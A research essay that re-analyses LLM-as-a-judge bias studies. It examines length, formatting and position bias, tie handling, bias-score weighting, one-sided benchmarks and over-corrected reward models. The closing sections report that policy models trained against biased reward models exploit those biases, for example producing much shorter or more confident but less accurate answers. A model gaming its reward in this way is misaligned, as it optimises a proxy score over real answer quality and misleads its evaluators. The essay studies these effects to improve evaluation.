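The expanded answers in Soumik's length test average about 2.8 times the length of the originals, but 16 of the 50 are shorter than the originals. The first analysis scored by position, as if the longer answer always came first, so all five judges appeared to prefer shorter answers. The revised analysis scores by actual length, and three of the five judges prefer longer answers under this scoring.

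The two sets of scores together show where the preference comes from. Let *x* be the number of choices for the longer answer minus the number for the shorter one in the 34 pairs that came out as planned, and *y* the same for the 16 reversed pairs. Then

$$\text{score by position} = \frac{x-y}{50} \qquad \text{score by length} = \frac{x+y}{50}$$

Llama scored −0.20 by position and +0.44 by length, so *x* is 6 and *y* is 16. It chose the longer answer in all the reversed pairs, but preferred it only slightly in the other 34. The last two columns below come from the same calculation for each judge.

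| Judge | By position (first analysis) | By length (revised) | Implied score, 34 planned pairs | Implied score, 16 reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.20 | +0.44 | +0.18 | +1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.24 | +0.40 | +0.12 | +1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.36 | +0.24 | −0.09 | +0.94 |
| GPT-4o | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.21 | +0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.76 | −0.12 | −0.65 | +1.00 |

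This assumes that both analyses used the same verdicts. Three judges reach the maximum of 16 exactly and none exceeds it, which is consistent with that assumption. GPT-4o's row is the least certain because some of its other results changed between the two versions of the paper. For example, its accuracy on LLMBar fell from 81.4% to 73.4%.

If the calculation is right, most of the evidence that Llama and the two Gemini models prefer long answers comes from pairs in which an attempt to expand the original answer made it shorter. The judges may have rejected these failed expansions because they had lost content. On the 34 pairs that came out as planned, the margin of error is about 0.33 for most judges, so only Claude has a clear preference, which is for the shorter answer. Soumik has released the individual verdicts, so reporting the two groups separately would settle the question.

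The markdown scores also changed when Soumik showed those pairs in both orders instead of always putting markdown first. They ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 in the first analysis and from 0.10 to 0.76 in the revised one. GPT-4o's score fell the most, from at least 0.76 to 0.10, though new runs may explain part of the drop.

Parts of the paper still reflect the first analysis. One statement of the main claims reports a negative bias "on expansion pairs across all models", which the revised table contradicts. A passage on multiple testing gives *p* = 0.012 for the benefit of order-swapping to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the revised table gives 0.735. Anyone who quotes the paper's summary instead of its tables could report the opposite of its current finding on length.

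### Padding and natural length

Better measurements would probably still leave a difference, because padding makes an answer longer but no more informative, while a naturally longer answer may contain more filler, more substance or both. A judge that rewards substance and penalizes filler could show no length preference on natural pairs but clearly favor the shorter answer on padded ones. Recent judges may behave this way, since Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their LLM judges from 2026 were biased against padding.

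*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives a more convincing result for natural pairs than the MT-Bench correlations do. In 1,135 RewardBench pairs whose answers clearly differed in length, the preferred answer was the longer one 49.9% of the time, so length did not predict quality. GPT-6 chose the longer answer in 49.4% of them. Its accuracy was 91.7% when the wrong answer was at least twice as long as the right one and 90.7% when the wrong answer was less than half as long. A judge with a length bias should be less accurate in one of these cases than in the other.

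Natural answers don't always give that result. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how the same judge ranked different answers to the same medical question, controlling for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better on one set of questions, and between 1.66 and 3.00 places better on simulated medical conversations. Some of this improvement may be justified, since the comparison does not hold content fixed and a longer medical answer can cover more of what a patient needs to know.

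*JudgmentBench* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate length from quality, in this case with human judges. A model wrote answers of different intended quality, and the better answer was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons. The model then rewrote the answers to length targets that reversed which was longer, and the share of comparisons won by the better answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If the effects of length and quality simply add up, length accounted for about two thirds of the original advantage. But shortening the better answers may also have made them worse.

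A benchmark's results also depend on how close the two answers are in quality. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap between the two models widened. When one answer is obviously better, a mild preference for length can't change the verdict. *AudioJudge* (2025), which tests judges of spoken answers, therefore measures length bias only on pairs that people had rated as ties. Every judge significantly preferred the longer answer in those pairs. Including pairs with a clear winner would have made this preference look smaller.

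### Position bias and ties

The position scores raise a similar puzzle. Norman and colleagues report a score of 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They define the score as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts for the first answer. When a judge sees a pair in both orders and prefers the same answer each time, it picks the first position once and the second once. Only pairs on which its preference changes can move the share away from one half, so without ties the score can't exceed half the flip rate. Flash's flip rate on MT-Bench was 0.122, which would limit its score to 0.061.

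Ties could make up the difference if they count as verdicts against the first answer, but Flash would have had to declare a tie in both orders on at least 13% of pairs. In Soumik's baseline run on 400 MT-Bench pairs, it declared a tie on only 4%. A simpler explanation is that the published figure is the share for the first answer minus the share for the second. The limit would then be the full flip rate, and the scores of Flash, Qwen 3 8B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all lie within 0.006 of theirs. (Qwen's 0.192 would then mean a split of about 60 to 40, not 69 to 31.)

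On either reading, Flash's position bias is well above Soumik's limit of 0.04, probably mainly because the test items differ. Soumik's answers are identical, so a judge can call them a tie. The answers on MT-Bench differ, and a judge with no clear preference between them may choose based on their order.

Soumik's own results on MT-Bench support this. One of the tested methods shows the judge each pair in both orders and records a tie if its verdicts disagree. With this method, Flash lost 28 of its 212 verdicts for the first answer but only 6 of its 171 for the second, a net lean towards the first position of about 0.055 on Soumik's scale. The same calculation gives about 0.065 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are rough because a judge can also change its verdict by chance, but both are higher than any Soumik found with identical answers.

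They also reverse the order of the two Gemini models, since Norman and colleagues found almost no position bias in Pro. Norman and colleagues turned off Flash's built-in reasoning and limited Pro's to 128 tokens, which may matter. Less reasoning might make Flash rely more on position, but nobody has tested the two models with and without reasoning on these pairs.

Both studies let judges declare ties on MT-Bench, but how researchers treat those ties can still change which judge looks most biased. The judges made the following choices on the 30 markdown pairs that Soumik also gave to human annotators.

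| Judge | Chose markdown | Chose prose | Tie | Signed score | Markdown share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 0% | +0.93 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 0% | +0.80 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 0% | +0.67 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% | 23% | +0.70 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 7% | +0.13 | 57% |

Llama ranks fourth by the share of markdown choices, third by the signed score and second with ties excluded. It chose prose only once in 30 pairs. Whether Llama is less biased than Flash depends on whether a tie counts as an unbiased verdict or as no verdict.

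The prompt can even reverse the direction of a bias, so two studies that use the same model with different prompts may get different results. When Soumik told the judges to reason step by step before deciding, GPT-4o's length score went from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. The same prompt reduced Claude's markdown score from 0.68 to 0.49.

### Why "the largest bias" has no fixed meaning

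Soumik calls the preference for markdown the dominant bias. This holds for most of the five judges, but Llama scored higher for length (+0.44) than for markdown (+0.40). Counting only the 34 planned length pairs would reverse that order.

Even with perfect data, the comparison would depend on how strongly the benchmark applies each feature. Imagine a judge for which each doubling of an answer's length multiplies the odds of choosing it by 1.8, and markdown multiplies the odds by 2.5. On pairs of equal quality with no ties, it would have these signed scores:

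| Change to one answer | Signed score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as long | +0.17 |
| 2.8 times as long | +0.41 |
| 8 times as long | +0.71 |
| Markdown added | +0.43 |

For the same judge, a benchmark that pads answers to 1.5 times their length would show a much larger bias for formatting than for length. One that pads them to 2.8 times would show the two biases as about equal, and one that pads them to eight times would show a much larger bias for length. None of these results would be wrong, but each ranking would reflect the amount of padding as much as the judge.

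Real judges may not respond this smoothly. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in many languages, LLM judges chose the longer answer about 60% of the time when it was 40 to 100 words longer, but less often when it was more than 100 words longer. *PARIKSHA* suggests that some of the longest answers may have contained gibberish. Human annotators preferred the longer answer slightly more than the LLM judges did.

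Benchmarks rarely standardize the strength of each bias cue. The padding prompt in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) calls for redundant phrases and sentences but sets no target length, so the amount of padding depends on the model that writes it. The bandwagon test in the same paper always uses a claimed majority of 90%. If padding changes more verdicts than the majority claim does, the reason could be that the model writing the padding was wordier.

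Some features also differ in kind, so their strength can't be measured on a common scale. *Inside the Unfair Judge* tests seven bias types. For four of them, including bandwagon and prestige, it only adds a note before or after the answer. For authority, it inserts citation markers but otherwise leaves the prose unchanged, while for length and sentiment it rewrites the prose. An answer's length can be doubled, but it isn't clear what doubling prestige would mean.

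A benchmark could make its ranking of biases meaningful by measuring how much formatting and length usually vary between answers to the same question, then applying a typical difference of each. The ranking would still depend on the dataset. In the samples that *JEV-as-a-Judge* uses, one answer was at least twice as long as the other in 760 of 1,500 RewardBench pairs, but in only 9 of 350 JudgeBench pairs. Length bias could therefore change many verdicts on the RewardBench sample and hardly any on the JudgeBench sample.

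A benchmark could also test each feature at several strengths and report the bias measured at each one. This takes more runs, but readers could then look up the strength that matches their own use. They could also see when one bias is larger than another at low strength but smaller at high strength, which can't be seen from a single number per bias.

### Why judges change places

Rankings of judges depend on the test as well. Norman and colleagues rank their 21 judges on three benchmarks by Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement with the labels:

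$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* the agreement expected by chance. Llama 3.3 70B ranks 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. GPT-4o drops from 8th to 18th, and Minimax M2.7 rises from 17th to 5th.

These benchmarks test different abilities. MT-Bench uses human preferences as labels, while *JudgeBench* (2024) labels answers by whether they are correct, on difficult questions in areas such as mathematics and coding. One model writes both answers in each JudgeBench pair, and the right and wrong answers average 562 and 561 tokens, so a judge gets little help from differences in length or writing style. Llama was right on 66.4% of these pairs, where guessing would give about 50%, but on MT-Bench it matched human preferences almost as well as the best judges did.

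The ranks on MT-Bench also rest on very small differences. The 21 judges span 13.5 points of kappa there (0.376 to 0.511), compared with 60.4 on JudgeBench (0.271 to 0.875). The average gap between neighbours on MT-Bench is about 0.7 points. Using Llama's raw agreement from Soumik's run, the margin of error for its kappa is about 3 points in each direction. A rise or fall of 3 points from 0.465 would put Llama anywhere from 2nd to about 15th. (Judges that see the same pairs can be compared more precisely than this, but many MT-Bench pairs share a question, which works in the opposite direction.)

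Human disagreement is one reason for the narrow range. In the original MT-Bench study, two people agreed on 81% of the comparisons that neither called a tie. The judges in Norman and colleagues' study agreed with the human label on 79% to 85% of comparisons without human ties. When judges already agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, a better judge can score only slightly higher.

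Ties narrow the range further. Llama's raw agreement (84.1%) leaves out the pairs that people called ties, while its kappa (0.465) apparently includes them. Norman and colleagues attribute the large gap between the two figures to the correction for chance, but with three balanced labels, chance agreement would be about one third and 84.1% would give a kappa of about 0.76. In Soumik's sample, people called 24% of the pairs ties, while four of the five judges did so on only 3% to 4%. Llama's agreement over all pairs was 65.0%, which gives a kappa of 0.44, close to Norman and colleagues' figure. A low kappa on MT-Bench therefore partly reflects how rarely a judge calls a tie.

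The choice of statistic changes the ranking even within MT-Bench. Claude Sonnet 4 is 13th by kappa and 6th by raw agreement.

JudgeBench and RewardBench, both designed so that each item has a clearly better answer, rank the judges in a similar order. Their rank correlation, calculated from the published ranks, is 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. MT-Bench, which is based on individual preferences, has a correlation of only about 0.5 with each of them.

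Harder items can also change how judges rank by bias. When the order of the two answers was swapped, Llama changed its verdict on 7.7% of MT-Bench pairs and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 12.3%. On JudgeBench, Llama changed its verdict on 25.3% and Haiku on 16.4%. Order has more influence when a judge can't tell which answer is correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely had this difficulty, changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. A ranking by position bias therefore partly reflects which judges find the items hard.

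### How the weights decide a close ranking

An overall bias score also depends on the weight chosen for each bias type. On JudgeBiasBench, o4-mini and Kimi K2 have nearly equal overall bias sensitivity rates, 12.3% and 12.4%. But o4-mini lost 30.5% of its correct verdicts on length and 9.1% on position, while Kimi K2 lost 13.0% on length and 25.4% on position.

Zhou and colleagues weight each bias by its number of items, which depends mostly on how many items the verifier removed. The position items did not go through that check, and position bias counts for 11.1% of the overall score, compared with 6.5% for length bias, though nobody decided that position bias matters more. The table shows the scores recalculated with other weights.

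| Weights | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By number of items, as published | 10.2 | 11.8 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| Twelve types equally | 10.1 | 12.1 | 13.3 | 11.9 |
| Four categories equally | 11.3 | 11.3 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Nine types used for reward models, by number of items | 8.5 | 12.0 | 14.1 | 9.1 |

Kimi ranks last under the published weights but second if all twelve bias types count equally. Zhou and colleagues group the types into four categories: superficial quality, context, presentation and diversity. Presentation contains only position bias, so weighting the categories equally makes position bias a quarter of the total, and Kimi falls well behind the other judges. Claude is first or tied for first among the four judges under all three weightings.

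The last row matters for comparisons with reward models, whose overall scores cover only nine of the twelve types. On those nine, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 11.4%, between Kimi at 9.1% and o4-mini at 14.1%. Comparing its score with their twelve-type scores would make it look better than both. Kimi's score improves without the other three types because they include position and bandwagon, two of the three types on which it did worst.

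Even Kimi's 25.4% on position may reflect unstable verdicts rather than a preference for the first answer, because the benchmark counts losses from either as position bias. The better answer always comes first in the original version of that test, so a judge that prefers the first answer should do well there. Qwen3-8B, which strongly prefers the first answer, was right on 86.4% of the original items. Kimi was right on only 67.6%, compared with 78% to 80% for the other three judges in the table.

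The best weights depend on how the judge is used. Someone who shows the judge every pair in both orders and accepts only consistent verdicts has already dealt with much of the position bias, so they could give it little weight. Kimi would then look better than o4-mini. Someone who shows each pair once, with answers of similar length, would have more reason to choose o4-mini.

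## Whether a high score means an unbiased judge

A judge that always chose the shorter answer would get all 17 length items in EvalBiasBench right, because the wrong answer in each is the longer one. A judge that always chose the longer answer would get none right, though the two judges are equally biased.

A test is one-sided if the answer with the irrelevant feature is always the wrong one. EvalBiasBench is largely one-sided, as are the seven rewritten bias types in JudgeBiasBench, the verbosity set by Yang and colleagues, and the authority, confidence and formatting sets by Yin and colleagues. A high score on such a test rules out a strong preference for the feature, but not a bias against it. This problem is most serious for judges trained on items of the same kind, because they can easily learn to reject any answer with the feature.

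### Judges that do better with the bias added

Zhou and colleagues trained judges on such items, a method they call bias-aware training. They started with ordinary preference pairs and had GPT-4o write extra wrong answers, each with a subtle mistake and one very prominent irrelevant feature. They left the right answers unchanged. For position, bandwagon and reflection bias, they changed the order of the answers or the prompt instead.

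The generative judge was first trained to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning on 100 items per bias type, then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. The reward models were trained to score the correct answer above both the ordinary wrong answer and the biased ones.

In the table, "ordinary" means training without the biased answers. The last column is calculated from the other three and is approximate.

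| Judge | Training | Accuracy on original items | Accuracy with bias added | BSR | Wrong verdicts that became right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, generative | Ordinary | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, generative | Bias-aware | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | Ordinary | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | Bias-aware | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% | 58% |
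| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | Ordinary | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | Bias-aware | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% | 60% |

After bias-aware training, all three judges were more accurate when the biasing feature was present than when it was absent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the judges learned to discount irrelevant features and concentrate on quality. But a judge that ignored the feature should do about equally well in both cases. The gain of 5 to 6.5 points suggests the judges treated the feature as a sign of a wrong answer, which it nearly always was in their training data.

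The number of changed verdicts also suggests this. Adding the bias changed about 30% of the Llama reward model's verdicts after ordinary training and 21% after bias-aware training. Few of these changes can be random, because a reward model gives the same answer practically the same score each time. The edits therefore still had a large effect after bias-aware training, but most of the changes were then from wrong to right.

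Another possible explanation is that the rewritten pairs are easier to judge, since the verifier checked only those pairs. This would help even a judge that ignored the feature. However, all 18 judges that Zhou and colleagues tested without such training lost accuracy when the bias was added. Even Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two reward models with the lowest BSR, fell from 83.0% to about 81.5%. If the rewritten pairs are easier, the effect was too small to outweigh these judges' remaining biases. Most likely, the trained judges penalise at least some of the features, though we can't tell from the overall scores which ones or how strongly.

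Zhou and colleagues' main evidence for their reading is that the judges still did well on general benchmarks. On RewardBench, the bias-aware reward models scored slightly higher than the ordinary ones (90.6% against 89.9% for Qwen, 89.9% against 89.4% for Llama). On JudgeBench, whose labels depend on correctness, all three bias-aware judges scored lower, by 2.6 to 4.0 points. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 350 pairs, which would make each drop 9 to 14 pairs, so the drops could be chance. Penalizing confident or well-formatted answers might barely lower scores on these benchmarks if right and wrong answers have those features about equally often.

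Larger amounts of biased training data did clearer harm. When the ratio of biased to ordinary pairs rose from 1:4 to 3:4, the generative judge's RewardBench score fell from 79.7% to 72.3%. At the higher ratio, its accuracy was 70.0% on original items and 78.9% on biased ones. Zhou and colleagues warn that too many biased answers can encourage "overfitting to bias-related attributes".

### The control that would decide

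The two readings imply different results when the better answer has the feature. A judge that penalises confident language should then become less accurate, while one that ignores it should stay equally accurate. The table gives made-up results for three judges that are each right on 75 of 100 pairs when neither answer has the feature.

| Judge | Neither answer has the feature | Wrong answer has it | Right answer has it |
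|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the feature | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Prefers the feature | 75 | 60 | 86 |
| Penalises the feature | 75 | 86 | 60 |

A one-sided benchmark includes only the middle column, where the judge that penalises the feature looks best. The JudgeBiasBench pipeline could produce the last column if the rewriting model added the feature to the better answer and removed it from the worse one. The pairs in the first column should also go through a neutral rewrite, so that general tidying doesn't count as an effect of the feature.

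JudgeBiasBench already contains a small test of this kind. In the training data, statements about gender and race appear in wrong answers, but in the benchmark they open the better answer. A judge that learned to penalise them should therefore lose accuracy on those items. These items make up 624 of the 3,004 for reward models, but Zhou and colleagues report only overall scores for the trained judges. The Llama model's BSR of 9.3% doesn't rule out a large loss there, because the model could have lost up to 45% of its right verdicts on these items if it lost none elsewhere. Publishing the scores by bias type would be an easy first check.

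Yang and colleagues ran a reversed test on their bias detector, a separate model that reads a judge's verdict and decides whether bias caused it. They trained one version on yes-or-no labels alone and another on written explanations as well. The label-only version did well on the normal test set, but its accuracy fell to zero on a set of maths items in which the longer answer was always right. It had apparently learned to treat any verdict for the longer answer as biased. The version trained on explanations remained accurate on this set and on another in which the majority was always right. One-sided training data can therefore teach a detector a shortcut that an ordinary test set will not reveal, though training on explanations can prevent this.

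Yin and colleagues tried to reduce bias by prompting alone. In one method, a prompt warns the judge about the bias before it sees the answers, which raised Gemma 4 26B from 51.0% to 74.8% on their authority items. In the other, the judge reviews its own verdict for signs of bias and then decides again. They report that this review never turned a right verdict wrong on the authority items, and conclude that it did not over-correct. But those items put the fake citations on the wrong answers, so under either method, a judge that became suspicious of every citation could only have improved. A fair test would include right answers with genuine citations.

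### Reward models that penalise long answers

Over-correction occurs in reward models that people use. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems with three kinds of answer: correct answers averaging 171 words, incorrect answers averaging 184, and padded correct answers averaging 477. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

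An older model based on DeBERTa did much better when the correct answer was padded, which is the familiar bias towards length. Several newer models did worse with padding, sometimes choosing a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can create the opposite bias.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B was one of the models that over-corrected. On JudgeBiasBench, the two Skywork-Reward-V2 models had the lowest BSRs for length of the seven reward models, at 12.5% and 15.5%. Some of that apparent robustness may be a bias against long answers, which would lower the BSR because the length items test only for a preference for longer answers.

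The evidence doesn't show that this model scores longer answers lower everywhere. Across the varied answers in RewardBench 2, its scores rose slightly with length (a rank correlation of 0.27), perhaps because the longer answers there were better. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the padded maths answers, and any mistakes it introduced would justify some of the lower scores.

### Tests in which the longer answer is better

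Soumik's 25 truncation pairs, in which the longer answer is the complete one, are a simple check for over-correction. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the complete answer in all 25 pairs, GPT-4o in 24 and Llama 3.3 70B in 22.

The result is most useful for Claude, whose length score leaned slightly towards shorter answers (−0.12). Claude chose the longer answer in all 25 pairs where the extra text had real content, so it was not just rejecting length. Its true failure rate on such items is probably below about 11%.

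The check is still weak. Removing 60% of an answer damages it so obviously that a moderate bias against long answers would seldom change the verdict. The complete answer also always comes first, so a judge that always chose the first answer would score 100%. Showing the pairs in both orders and cutting some answers by only 10% or 20% would make the test more sensitive.

Another design tests for length bias in both directions. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) includes pairs with a long correct solution and a short wrong one, and pairs with the lengths reversed. If the two kinds are equally common, a judge that always chooses the shorter answer scores 50%. A third kind pairs a bare correct answer with a long wrong solution. With equal numbers of all three, the same judge would score 67%, so such a benchmark should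 report each direction separately.

### Whether training gains carry over

If training makes a judge less biased in general, it should also help on benchmarks that other people built. Park and colleagues raised their judge's score on EvalBiasBench from 66.3% to 85.0% by training it on OffsetBias, a data set of counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues later used the same data and found a much smaller effect on JudgeBiasBench, but the two experiments differ in several ways.

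| | Park and colleagues, generative judge | Zhou and colleagues, generative judge | Zhou and colleagues, reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B |
| Other training data | 268,000 human preference examples | Pairs from GRAM-fine-tuning-65K | Pairs from GRAM-fine-tuning-65K |
| Method without OffsetBias | Supervised fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Training to widen the score gap |
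| Method with OffsetBias | Supervised fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning only | Training to widen the score gap |
| Result | Accuracy 66.3% → 85.0% | BSR 20.7% → 20.5% | BSR 33.3% → 29.6% and 31.2% → 27.7% |

The middle result is weak evidence about the data, because only the judge trained without OffsetBias had reinforcement learning. Supervised training on OffsetBias and ordinary preference data together lowered the Qwen judge's BSR by 6.4 points, from 26.9% before any training. A judge with supervised training on the ordinary data alone would show how much of this drop came from OffsetBias.

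The reward models allow a cleaner comparison, because the training method stayed the same. With OffsetBias, the accuracy of Zhou and colleagues' reward models on the biased items rose by 4.0 and 3.5 points. Park and colleagues' merged reward model gained 6.2 points on EvalBiasBench, from 71.3% to 77.5%. Zhou and colleagues did no merging, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but for reward models the difference in gains between the two benchmarks is modest.

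The larger gap for generative judges comes partly from which bias types each benchmark includes. Park and colleagues' judge got 30 more of 160 verdicts right, and 15 of those 30 were among the 26 verdicts on the 13 empty-reference items, where accuracy rose from 34.6% to 92.3%. JudgeBiasBench has no such items. On length and concreteness, which both benchmarks include, the judge got only 5 more of 62 verdicts right, because most were already right.

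JudgeBiasBench also favors bias-aware training, because Zhou and colleagues designed that training to target the same twelve bias types that the benchmark covers. They did not test their judges on EvalBiasBench, which would favor OffsetBias.

Yang and colleagues' detector shows a similar pattern. Its 8-billion-parameter version raised the accuracy of eight judges by an average of 37.2 points on the team's own verbosity set. Average accuracy rose only from 68.1% to 69.1% on verbosity items from LLMBar, and from 70.5% to 72.6% on those from JudgeBench. With a 14-billion-parameter version, these averages rose to 79.2% and 77.3%.

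The smaller detector transferred poorly to new judges and new biases. When Yin and colleagues used it with three newer judges, accuracy fell in five of nine tests on authority, confidence and formatting, although it rose for all three judges on authority. The detector also made all three less consistent when the order of the answers was swapped, even though its training covered position bias. For Gemma 4 26B, consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%.

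### Training data that resembles the test

A gain on another benchmark can still come from similarities in how the items were made. About a third of OffsetBias consists of "off-topic" items, which Park and colleagues made in much the same way as LLMBar's GPTInst subset. In both, GPT-4 wrote an instruction similar to the original, and its response to that new instruction was used as the wrong answer. For the other two thirds of OffsetBias, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote answers with specified faults, such as a false fact or a missing part.

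To find out what each kind contributed, they retrained the judge without it. MT-Bench in this table means agreement with earlier preference labels.

| Training data | LLMBar | HHH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of OffsetBias | 81.4% | 88.7% | 80.5% |
| Without off-topic items | 67.2% | 88.5% | 80.1% |
| Without items with specified faults | 77.6% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

Removing the off-topic items lowered the score on LLMBar by 14.2 points and had almost no effect elsewhere. The judge trained without any OffsetBias data scored about 69.1% on LLMBar, so the off-topic items account for the entire improvement there.

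The subsets fit this explanation fairly well. OffsetBias raised accuracy by 18.4 points on GPTInst and 16.8 on Neighbor, which also uses answers to a similar instruction. Accuracy rose by only 1.0 point on GPTOut, where the wrong answer responds to the original instruction. But it rose by 14.1 points on the hand-written Manual subset, so the judge learned more than GPT-4's way of varying an instruction. The LLMBar gain is good evidence that the judge can check whether an answer addresses the right task, a useful skill for any judge, but weak evidence that it resists other biases.

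Park and colleagues did not report the same ablation for EvalBiasBench. The wrong answers in its content-continuation and nested-instruction items also complete a different task from the one requested, so the off-topic training data may have helped there too.

### Gains on general benchmarks

The best argument for small bias benchmarks is that training judges against the weaknesses they exposed also improved judging in general. After training on OffsetBias, Park and colleagues' judge agreed with human preferences 77.9% of the time on MT-Bench, up from 73.7%, and 83.6% of the time on the honesty part of HHH, up from 76.2%. It also made the same choice when the order of the responses was swapped in 89.0% of cases, up from 79.5%, although OffsetBias wasn't aimed at position bias.

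The MT-Bench result is also some evidence against over-correction. GPT-4 wrote most of the wrong answers in OffsetBias, so a judge trained on it might have learned to reject anything that reads like GPT-4. MT-Bench includes answers from GPT-4, which people often prefer, so a judge that did this would probably have agreed with people less. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a set of counterexamples "naturally introduces a bias in the opposite direction" and advise using it only alongside other preference data. It made up about 3% of the examples in their own training.

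The merged reward model's average RewardBench score rose from 85.8% to 89.8%. The largest gain was on the Chat Hard section, from 65.1% to 80.7%, but that section consists mostly of LLMBar items. Without that section, accuracy still rose from about 88% to 91%, mainly because of the reasoning section. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4% to 97.2%.

Zhou and colleagues did not reproduce the RewardBench gain. When they added OffsetBias, their two reward models' scores fell from 89.9% to 89.3% and from 89.4% to 87.3%. Different starting data or the lack of merging could explain this. Park and colleagues' experiments did show an improvement in general judging, but other developers can't assume they will get the same gain.

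### From benchmark scores to practical harm

There is little evidence on whether a judge with a better bias score also produces fairer rankings. Soumik measured both bias and agreement with people. A prompt that combined step-by-step reasoning, a scoring guide and an order swap improved agreement but did not measurably reduce bias. Agreement on MT-Bench rose from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, from 65.0% to 69.5% for Llama, and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The length scores of all three moved towards longer answers, by 0.12 to 0.26, and Claude's markdown score rose from 0.68 to 0.73, but with so few test pairs these increases may be due to chance.

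Fein and colleagues tested a more direct use, in which a reward model picks the best of many answers. They found and removed a direction in each reward model's internal activity that separated padded answers from concise ones. On new maths problems with 64 candidate answers each, the average correlation between reward and length fell in magnitude from 0.076 to 0.007. Although this removed nearly all of the measured length bias, the share of correct picks rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

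Training can exploit much smaller biases. A common method rewards a model for high-scoring answers but penalises it for moving away from its starting behaviour. For a prompt *x*, the fully trained model would produce an answer *y* with probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π_ref is the starting model, *R* is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty for change. If β is 0.02 and an irrelevant feature adds 0.1 to the reward, the feature multiplies an answer's odds by *e*⁵, or about 150. Actual training usually stops well short of this. On JudgeBiasBench, the scores that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B gave to better and worse answers differed by 9.15 on average, so a shift of 0.1 would hardly ever change a verdict, and BSR would miss it.

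*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows this kind of exploitation in an experiment that used a learned critic's score as the reward. The uncorrected critic favoured short answers, and training against it made answers 35.2% shorter. With increasingly strong corrections for length, the change in answer length was −4.2%, +12.8% and, at full strength, +33.6%. Even after the full correction, the score fell with length among correct answers (a correlation of −0.26) and rose with it among incorrect ones (+0.22), and a single correlation over all the answers could have hidden both trends.

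Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and subtracted points for length. The answers became shorter but more confident, and accuracy fell on the open questions of TriviaQA but did not change on multiple-choice questions. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had started, so the penalty caused the harm. The penalty was severe. At the highest setting, it subtracted 8 points for every 100 tokens, nearly as much as the average gap of 9.15.

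Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the true quality of every answer is known. This is because training leads the model to produce new answers, and two reward models that score the whole test set identically may score those new answers differently. A two-sided benchmark would catch overcorrection on the answers it contains, but it would not remove this limit.

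They reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias and found none with the evidence needed to confirm success. They recommend using the corrected reward model to select answers or train a model, starting from at least two different models, then measuring correctness and changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. Zhou and colleagues tested their bias-aware reward models only on labelled pairs, so we don't know whether training with the one that scored 9.3% would produce a better model than training with the one that scored 31.2%.
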